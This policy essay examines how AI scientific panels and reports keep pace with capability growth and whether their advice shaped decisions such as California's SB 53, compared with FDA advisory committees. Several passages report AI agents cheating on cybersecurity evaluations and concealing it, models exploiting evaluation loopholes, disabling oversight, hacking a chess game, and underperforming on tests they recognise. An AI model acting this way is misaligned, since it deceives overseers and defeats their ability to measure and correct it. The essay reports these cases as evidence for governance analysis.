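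The European Commission appointed its AI Scientific Panel 350 days after opening applications. *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) gave applicants 90 days to respond, so the Commission spent the other 260 days choosing and appointing members. The UN had more than twice as many applicants, but the General Assembly appointed the members 140 days after the call opened, which the UN dates to 25 September 2025. The EU has stricter rules on nationality and industry ties, but these probably don't explain the extra seven months.

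The UN panel took less than the full 67 days to write its brief. OpenAI and the three outside researchers published their findings about the attack on 26 August, and the panel's brief came out 26 days later.

Even a prompt report ages after publication. By early December 2026, the newest evidence in the February report was a year old. If a yearly report comes out two months after its evidence cutoff, its newest evidence is two months old at publication and 14 months old when the next report appears. If task length doubled every four months, it would grow more than elevenfold in 14 months.

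### Does task length really grow eightfold in a year?

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the length of tasks models can complete with 80% success, a measure developed by METR, was doubling every 4.2 months. Anthropic, which benefits when its products look impressive, gives a doubling time of roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026), which would mean an eightfold increase in a year.

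The yearly increase is sensitive to the doubling time. The UN panel cites a range of four to seven months, and a seven-month doubling time gives an increase of about 3.3-fold over a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would make the increase about 17-fold.

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and most of its tasks involve software. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so this measure can't show whether the newest models are still on the trend. An eightfold increase in the length of tasks a model can complete doesn't make it eight times as useful or dangerous. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results don't reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world.

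### A finding that soon went out of date

In the February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could "reliably" handle some coding jobs that take a person around half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. By 11 May, METR had published a result of 3.1 hours at 80% success. "Reliably" is imprecise, but if it means roughly 80% success, METR's figure is about six times the report's. Even an official who expected the report's growth rate, roughly a tripling per year, to continue would have predicted only an hour and a half by early 2027.

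The figure was reasonable given the evidence published before December. But an official who still relied on it in June would have thought that agents could only fix a small bug, when the best ones could often do work that would take a person most of a morning.

Other findings in the report have stayed relevant longer. Bengio and colleagues warned that models were increasingly finding loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. That summer OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations and concealed their attempts, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The warning outlasted the half-hour figure, which measured the best models at one moment, because it described a weakness in how developers test models. Officials need new measurements every few months, but explanations of why tests fail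 can usually wait for an annual report.

### Waiting too long or acting too soon

Faster reports would be less out of date, but often there is no firm evidence to report. Governments must then choose between acting early, when they may make the wrong decision, and waiting, when they may act too late. Bengio and colleagues describe this as the evidence dilemma.

Waiting for proof of harm is dangerous with open-weight models, because developers can't recall them after release and users can remove their safeguards fairly easily. If researchers prove a year later that a model helps people make biological weapons, a ban will do little about the copies already in circulation.

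Acting early can also go wrong. Rules based on training computation, for example, rest on the assumption that developers improve models mainly by using more computing power to train them. But Bengio and colleagues report that improvements have increasingly come from refining models after their initial training and from letting them use more computing power when answering. A training threshold doesn't count the computing power used to answer. Lawmakers can correct this, but by then companies and regulators will have built their procedures around the old threshold.

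### Can a demand for evidence be an excuse for delay?

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that governments can make the dilemma worse by demanding too much evidence before they act. Some harms produce evidence more readily than others. Companies may keep failures to themselves. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Subtle social harms are hard to measure in a laboratory. A good safety record is also weak evidence against a future disaster. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded.

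A government with a high standard of evidence will therefore tend to neglect hidden, subtle and unprecedented harms. Tobacco and fossil fuel interests took advantage of this by promoting biased science and calling for more research, which helped delay regulation for years. This history doesn't show that everyone who asks for more evidence about AI is acting in bad faith, and the three researchers warn against assuming so.

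Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell base their solution on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation limits how they do it, for example by making them register a model or report an incident. The researchers accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had adopted nine of them in full as of February 2025, while the UK and the United States had adopted only one each, a government AI institute.

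They criticised a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wanted strong evidence of a risk before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. The critics argued that the article's proposals were too vague and that five of its authors had failed to disclose ties to companies.

In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues set out a fuller position that addresses much of this criticism. They acknowledge that industries have used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and argue that policy should generate evidence as well as follow it. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, and monitor harms after release. They also want researchers who test models in good faith to be protected from lawsuits and account bans. They say governments should prioritize measures already backed by good evidence, such as fixing insecure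 software that hackers can attack with or without AI.

The two groups agree on much of what governments should do now. Both want outside testing, more disclosure and better reporting of harm, and neither would wait for proof of catastrophe. They disagree more about what should trigger a rule. Bommasani and colleagues are wary of relying on training computation alone. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell would accept such a crude threshold for process rules, because the worst likely result is some unnecessary paperwork.

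Their common ground is probably the best response to the evidence dilemma, since a government can easily repeal a reporting rule that proves useless. But even though the EU already requires companies to report serious incidents, the Commission still learned of some from the press. A reporting rule also doesn't stop a dangerous release while the evidence comes in.

### Publishing sooner

Expert bodies can publish updates between their main reports. The International AI Safety Report had two in late 2025, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) said it would update its Preliminary Report throughout the year. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested reports every six months, with extra ones when necessary. A working group would publish a preliminary draft once its members had approved it, then consult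 a wider expert committee before finishing it. If each report came out two months after its evidence cutoff, the latest report's cutoff would never be more than eight months old.

The draft would go public before the wider committee had checked it. A working group of computer scientists might approve a claim about jobs that an economist would have questioned, and journalists would quote it before anyone corrected it. That risk is acceptable for new measurements, which readers can compare with the original results, but a new judgement on a question such as how likely we are to lose control of AI should wait for the whole panel.

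A brief on a recent incident reaches officials while they are still paying attention. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief on the Hugging Face attack as world leaders were gathering in New York. With another month of review, the brief would have come out after the gathering.

But thematic briefs get less scrutiny than annual reports, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out, and their wording suffers. Tucker and colleagues object to the panel's statement that agents "willingly" risked getting no reward for the benefit of the group. They argue that the agents' messages reflect only what output was plausible given their training and context, and can't show intentions. Whether or not they are right, an outside reviewer could have asked the panel to delete "willingly" and describe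 what the agents did.

Incidents are also a poor guide to which subjects matter most. An attack on a well-known company gives a panel an obvious date to start work, but a slow decline in people's ability to check AI's answers does not. The UN panel partly avoided this problem by choosing capacity-building for its next brief. It could also recover some of the lost scrutiny after publication by inviting corrections from experts at frontier developers and AI safety institutes and committing to publish a revised version within two months. Guterres encouraged these experts to engage further with the panel's work, according to dpa-AFX.

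### Keeping reviewers ready

A standing roster saves the time it takes to find experts. The EU needed 350 days to recruit its panel, but the AI Office sent its questions about the summer's incidents only 28 days after the panel's special meeting on them. The UN panel could likewise recruit 50 specialists in advance as outside reviewers and ask five of them to comment on each brief within a week. Its first brief would then have taken 74 days instead of 67.

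The drawback of a roster is that nobody runs a new search for the best-qualified and most independent reviewers for each job. A biologist with no industry ties when she joins may be working for a developer a year later. Reviewers' expertise can also become dated. Members of the EU panel serve two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. If task length doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold during one term. Good specialists keep learning, but someone chosen for her skill at testing chatbots may know little about how hundreds of agents behave together. Organisers could ask reviewers to declare their interests again before each task, and replace a third of the roster every year.

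### Deciding in advance

With conditional advice, experts and officials agree in advance how to respond if a certain capability appears. Bommasani and colleagues note that governments already use such rules in fiscal, climate and disaster policy. People can agree on how to respond to a danger even if they disagree about when it will arrive.

Suppose a government had decided in May 2026 to require outside checks on a developer's containment measures once a model could complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. Models would reach that level from METR's figure of 3.1 hours in about five and a half months if task length doubled every four months, or nine and a half months if it doubled every seven. The government wouldn't have to know which estimate was right, because the rule would apply whenever a model reached the threshold.

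Even a panel that is not allowed to recommend policy can contribute to such a rule. The UN panel could define a capability and explain how to test for it, leaving governments to decide how to respond. Guterres has also noted a call for countries to explore an international institution that could, among other things, convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds, which somebody would need to define.

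The weakness of conditional advice is that reviewers approve the response before they have seen the evidence that triggers it. Eight-hour tasks might be a bad measure of whether a model can escape, so the rule could burden safe models and miss dangerous ones. Models that recognise a test may also do worse on it than they could, in which case the rule wouldn't apply when it should. Under companies' own safety frameworks, company staff usually judge whether a model has crossed a threshold.

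A government could reduce these risks by making the automatic response temporary. For example, it could delay a model's release for 30 days while reviewers from a standing roster examine the evidence. The reviewers might find that the threshold was badly chosen and recommend ending the delay early. If they needed the full 30 days, the burden of waiting would fall on the developer, and the public would not be exposed to the model in the meantime.

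## Has expert advice changed decisions?

It is hard to tell whether expert advice has changed decisions, because ministers can act on advice without mentioning it, or thank experts for reports they never use.

### What would count as influence?

Expert advice has influenced a decision if the decision differs from what it would otherwise have been, and documents show how the advice made the difference. Nobody can rerun a decision without the experts, so judging what would have been decided without them always takes some inference. Earlier drafts of a law and statements the decision maker made before receiving the advice can help. The best documents for showing how the advice changed the decision are amendments, minutes and written reasons.

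Citing expert advice does not show that the advice changed a decision. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the International AI Safety Report several times in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the state's bill on frontier AI. It quoted the report on the evidence dilemma and borrowed its three categories of risk. But those passages are background and don't explain why the bill has any particular clause.

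A match between a decision and expert advice does not show that the advice changed the decision, because a minister who has already decided can choose experts who are likely to agree.

### How often does the FDA follow its advisers?

Medicine has counts that AI governance lacks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies can sell, has committees of outside specialists who vote on questions such as whether to approve a drug. The FDA is free to ignore them. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of its human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. They could compare 298 votes with what the FDA had done by November 2022:

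| Committee's vote | Votes | FDA agreed |
|---|---|---|
| For a new drug | 147 | 142 (97%) |
| Against a new drug | 60 | 40 (67%) |
| For a new use of an existing drug | 36 | 33 (92%) |
| Against a new use | 21 | 18 (86%) |
| On safety measures, such as a label warning | 26 | 23 (88%) |
| On withdrawing a fast-tracked approval | 8 | 6 (75%) |
| All | 298 | 262 (88%) |

*Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports a similar rate, 85.2%, for 88 meetings during part of the same period.

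One year after advisory committees voted, the FDA had followed 85% of the votes for new drugs and 88% of the votes against them. It seems much readier to overrule a "no" than a "yes" when later decisions are counted, partly because approvals after a negative vote take longer. The median wait for these approvals was 700 days, compared with 74 days after a positive vote. In that time, new evidence may have emerged that the committee never saw.

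### Why doesn't agreement prove influence?

Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high rate of agreement. The advisers may often persuade the FDA. The rate could also be high without any influence, either because the advisers predict what the FDA was going to do anyway or because the FDA organises a committee in a way that favours the decision it wants.

Many cases are also easy. If the FDA and a committee never communicated, but each independently reached the right answer 94% of the time, they would still agree on about 89% of yes-or-no decisions (0.94² + 0.06²), almost exactly the rate that Daval and colleagues found.

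The FDA also chooses when to consult a committee. It held 50 of these meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. A high rate of agreement on that 6% is not evidence about the other 94%. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, interprets these findings to mean that the FDA uses committees for public legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before controversial reversals. The findings are consistent with that interpretation, but counts of meetings can't establish a motive.

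The FDA's relationship with its committees has since worsened. In 2025 it went against them in three of seven cases, compared with 16% of cases from 2020 to 2024, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Even at the old rate, three or more disagreements in seven cases would happen by chance about 9% of the time. Stronger evidence is that the FDA held no committee meetings on drugs for nine months, until 30 April 2026, according to McKenzie's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*. Meanwhile, the FDA had tried a different format, with two "expert panels", one on antidepressants in pregnancy and one on hormone therapy for menopause. Critics thought both were one-sided, as one would expect if an agency wanted support more than advice. In September 2026, however, the FDA (2026) announced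 a nationwide search for new committee members.

Individual decisions can be better evidence than the totals. Advisers voted to defer a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab until a trial had finished, and the FDA approved it only after the results came in. Advisers also wanted to wait for trial results on the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both without waiting. The pembrolizumab vote may have changed the FDA's decision, but only if the agency would otherwise have approved the new use sooner. A good study would record what the agency's staff thought before each vote, then look at the cases where the committee disagreed with them.

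### California's veto and the working group

In AI governance there are far too few decisions to count, so the evidence has to come from cases. California's is the best documented.

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to require developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. A new state board would have updated the law's scope and set standards for audits. Leading AI researchers disagreed publicly about the bill. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported it. Fei-Fei Li, a similarly eminent computer scientist at Stanford, opposed it because she thought it would hurt academic research and openly shared models.

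Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He wrote that it "could give the public a false sense of security" by focusing only on the most advanced models, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Distinguished experts had taken both sides, so it would be wrong to say that he ignored them.

California Governor Gavin Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to write a report on how the state should govern AI. Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court, leads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Chayes is dean of computing at Berkeley. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) later called their work an "empirical, science-based analysis" of what frontier models can do and the risks they pose.

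The group's process makes it less likely that Newsom wanted a justification for his veto, even though he chose a prominent opponent of the bill as one of its leaders. The group's draft of March 2025 had 24 named reviewers, including Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported SB 1047. The group then invited wider comments, and its final report of 17 June has a chapter on the criticisms and the changes the group made.

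*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* doesn't read like a defence of the veto either. It warned that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and possibly irreversible harm, and described experiments in which models tried to switch off oversight or cheated at chess by hacking the game. Newsom had objected to singling out the largest models, but the report accepted thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary". It endorsed no particular bill, so legislators had to turn its principles into law themselves.

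Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53, and said in February that he was "closely monitoring" the group's work. At that point the bill contained whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster. In July, about three weeks after the final report, he added requirements that developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

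### How much of the report became law?

The table compares the report's main recommendations with SB 53, as the Assembly committee described the bill shortly before it passed. A large developer is one with annual revenue over $500 million.

| Recommendation | What SB 53 requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers disclose their safety practices | Large developers publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks | Adopted |
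| Developers disclose how they protect model weights | The framework covers this | Adopted |
| Developers disclose tests before release, including how rigorous and independent outside tests were | Large developers summarise their risk assessments and the extent of outside involvement, but needn't describe the testers' access or pay | Weakened |
| Outsiders verify safety claims | Large developers explain their approach to using outsiders, but needn't use any | Weakened |
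| The law protects outside researchers who test models | Nothing | Absent |
| The law protects whistleblowers | Protection for employees who work on safety risks, but not for contractors | Adopted, narrowly |
| Developers or users report harm after release | Developers report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public can also report | Adopted, narrowly |
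| Developers disclose how they acquire training data | Nothing, though an earlier state law covers some of this | Absent |
| Developers disclose their models' effects on society | Nothing beyond incident reports | Absent |
| The state can adapt thresholds as AI changes | A state department recommends changes each year, but only the legislature can make them | Weakened |

Legislators kept a good deal of the report and acted on its concern about models that companies use internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use. The public can't read these summaries, but officials can learn from them about a dangerous model before anyone sells it.

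The definition of a critical incident is narrow, however. If someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model, the incident counts only if it causes death or injury. (The main exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.) The state could therefore fail to learn of the near misses that would be most useful for preventing a disaster.

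The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify", but the law relies much more on trust than on verification. A developer must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but nobody has to check its claims before a release. A developer could comply by publishing an honest account of rather poor safety practices.

### Was it the report or the lobbying?

Industry bargaining explains most of what SB 53 leaves out. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030. The committee recorded that legislators removed this requirement and several others "to address opposition concerns". They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

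The report doesn't deserve credit for everything that survived, either. SB 1047 already contained safety protocols and whistleblower protections, so Wiener didn't need the report to suggest them. Many leading companies had already published safety frameworks, so they could accept a law that largely required them to continue, and Anthropic supported it.

Most of the people who credit the report have an interest in doing so. When Newsom signed the bill, Wiener thanked him for convening the group and helping to refine the text, but Wiener had reason to thank a governor who had vetoed his previous bill. According to Datamation's *Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California's First AI Safety Regulations*, Cuéllar said that the law reflected the report's principles of transparency and "trust but verify", which he had helped to write. The Economic Security Project, whose affiliate co-sponsored the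 bill, said in a press release that the bill followed the group's recommendations. The order of events is better evidence, because Wiener expanded the bill soon after the final report, and the committee stated that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations".

The report probably changed the outcome, mainly by changing what Newsom was willing to sign. He had rejected a bill from the same senator a year earlier. SB 53 shared some of that bill's aims but was much narrower, and it followed an approach his own advisers had recommended. In his *SB 53 Signing Message* (2025), he stressed that the state would be better able to "monitor, evaluate, and respond to" critical safety incidents, which was also one of the report's main themes. He might have signed a narrow bill without the report, but he would have had a harder time explaining why he had changed his mind.

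The report had less effect where companies resisted. It recommended outside verification as a principle without specifying who should audit whom, how often, or from what date. Legislators could therefore drop audit requirements and still say they were following the report.

### What have ministers done with the International AI Safety Report?

Bengio and colleagues presented the 2026 edition at a summit in India that February. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records a session in which Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, explained why a small country needs such a report. Singapore doesn't build aircraft, she said, but it can't run a major airport without caring how safe they are. She added that ministers have to turn findings into "operable guardrails", usually standards, regulations and laws.

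Teo's main example was a law that makes online services remove harmful AI-generated images once notified. But Singapore had introduced it the year before, so the 2026 edition could not have prompted it. The 2025 edition might have, but Teo didn't say so. Her example shows that she and the report's writers share some concerns, but not that the report influenced the law.

In the same session, Bengio and Alondra Nelson, one of the report's senior advisers, said that a layer was missing between scientific evidence and legislation. Bengio suggested that scientists could set out possible policies and their likely consequences without choosing among them. That would help with Teo's earlier concern that poorly targeted rules would be a "false promise" to citizens, who would think the government had protected them when it hadn't.

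The United States appears not to have backed the 2026 edition of the report, since it had no nominee on the advisory panel. No public explanation is apparent. American legislators can still use the report, as California's did with the previous edition. But most of the leading developers are American, so the report may have lost some of its influence on the government with the most power over them.

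### Did the UN panel shape the Bridgetown call?

On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At the end, Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes a more ambitious call for states to develop the framework "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight".

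Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that the framework would include shared approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that lack the means to do these things. It would not be a treaty. Guterres said in his opening speech that countries didn't have to adopt a single approach, but could make their own more compatible by using comparable assessments and common terms (WAM, 2026).

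Some evidence suggests that the UN's scientific panel influenced this. In July, Guterres called its first report part of "a shared base of evidence", according to the United Nations. The panel's September brief discussed incident reporting and independent scrutiny, and Guterres proposed a similar approach to the General Assembly that month. The organisers also expected panel members to attend the summit, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

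But the people behind the summit mostly gave other reasons for it. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that the summit came amid rising concern about incidents in which models had hacked into websites. He added that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September, up from about 50 the year before. Guterres pointed to the incidents and to warnings from developers. Finland and Norway had already issued a call for control of frontier AI, and France had issued another. Governments would have known about the Hugging Face attack without the panel, and independent testing is an old idea.

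The panel may well have helped, but no public document shows that the call would have been different without it. The evidence of the panel's influence is slightly stronger on languages. In its work on capacity-building, the panel stressed the value of testing models in local languages, and one of its members, Vukosi Marivate, said that models did much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles (Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*). Guterres wanted countries to be able to test AI in their own contexts. This idea is more distinctive than oversight in general, so if governments agree on a framework that requires tests in local languages, that clause will be easier to trace to the panel.

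There is not yet much of a decision for expert advice to influence. The call came from the hosts, and it is unclear which governments will join. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres has also proposed a fund of about $3 billion to help countries develop AI expertise, but the closing declaration names no donors, and he leaves office at the end of December. Governments can take up the idea in May 2027, at the second Global Dialogue in New York.

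### Warnings that leaders rejected

A decision maker can understand a warning and still reject it. In September 2026, several leading industry figures, including executives linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, urged a slowdown in AI development. The heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. President Donald Trump rejected calls for guardrails and wrote that the only one AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026).

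The warnings may have had some effect. Later that month Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House accord, though there is no sign that an expert body drafted or reviewed its terms. The people who had asked for slower development or binding rules got neither.

Newsom also rejected a warning from eminent scientists when he vetoed SB 1047, but he gave reasons, and those reasons raised a question he could give to a working group. Trump's remark doesn't address any particular evidence, so experts can't tell from it what might change his mind.

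Ignoring advice can harm an agency when the advice is public. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab despite a nearly unanimous advisory vote against it. Daval and colleagues write that the fallout highlighted how much overruling advisers without adequate justification can hurt an agency's reputation. A committee whose advice is rejected may therefore still make officials more careful about the next case, although officials can also respond by no longer holding votes.

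### What do the successes have in common?

The strongest examples of expert advice changing decisions are those where the decision maker asked for it. Newsom commissioned the California report, and the FDA convenes its own committees, but no government commissioned the International AI Safety Report to help it decide on a particular law. Even the requested advice is weaker evidence than it seems, because a politician who asks for advice is probably ready to act already. Newsom might have commissioned the report because he already wanted to sign an AI law, in which case the report was only part of the reason California regulated AI.

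The advice also arrived while a decision was pending, so its use didn't depend on someone remembering it later. When the California group finished after about nine months, the legislature had a bill that Wiener could amend within weeks. Experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice when developers' legal duties were about to begin.

Expert advice is more likely to change decisions when it offers specific options. An FDA committee usually answers a yes-or-no question about one product, so anyone can see whether the agency followed its advice. California's experts were less specific, and the legislature greatly weakened their vaguest major recommendation, outside verification. They could have described two or three possible audit rules, with the likely cost of each, without endorsing a bill.

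A duty to reply to experts seems less essential to their influence, but it makes that influence much easier to see. American law gives the FDA 90 days after a drug committee's recommendation to announce a decision or explain the delay, and the agency must record its reasons. Neither Newsom nor the legislature had to answer the California report. Anthropic didn't have to revise its sabotage report after METR's criticisms either, but it did. The EU's Scientific Panel can oblige officials to consider its warnings, but its only known contribution to enforcement so far is some questions for companies.

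SB 53 will soon provide another test. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review recent evidence and recommend whether to change which models and developers the law covers. The legislature doesn't have to respond. If it changed the definitions, or explained in writing why it wouldn't, outsiders could judge the influence of the advice without inferring it from drafts and press releases.
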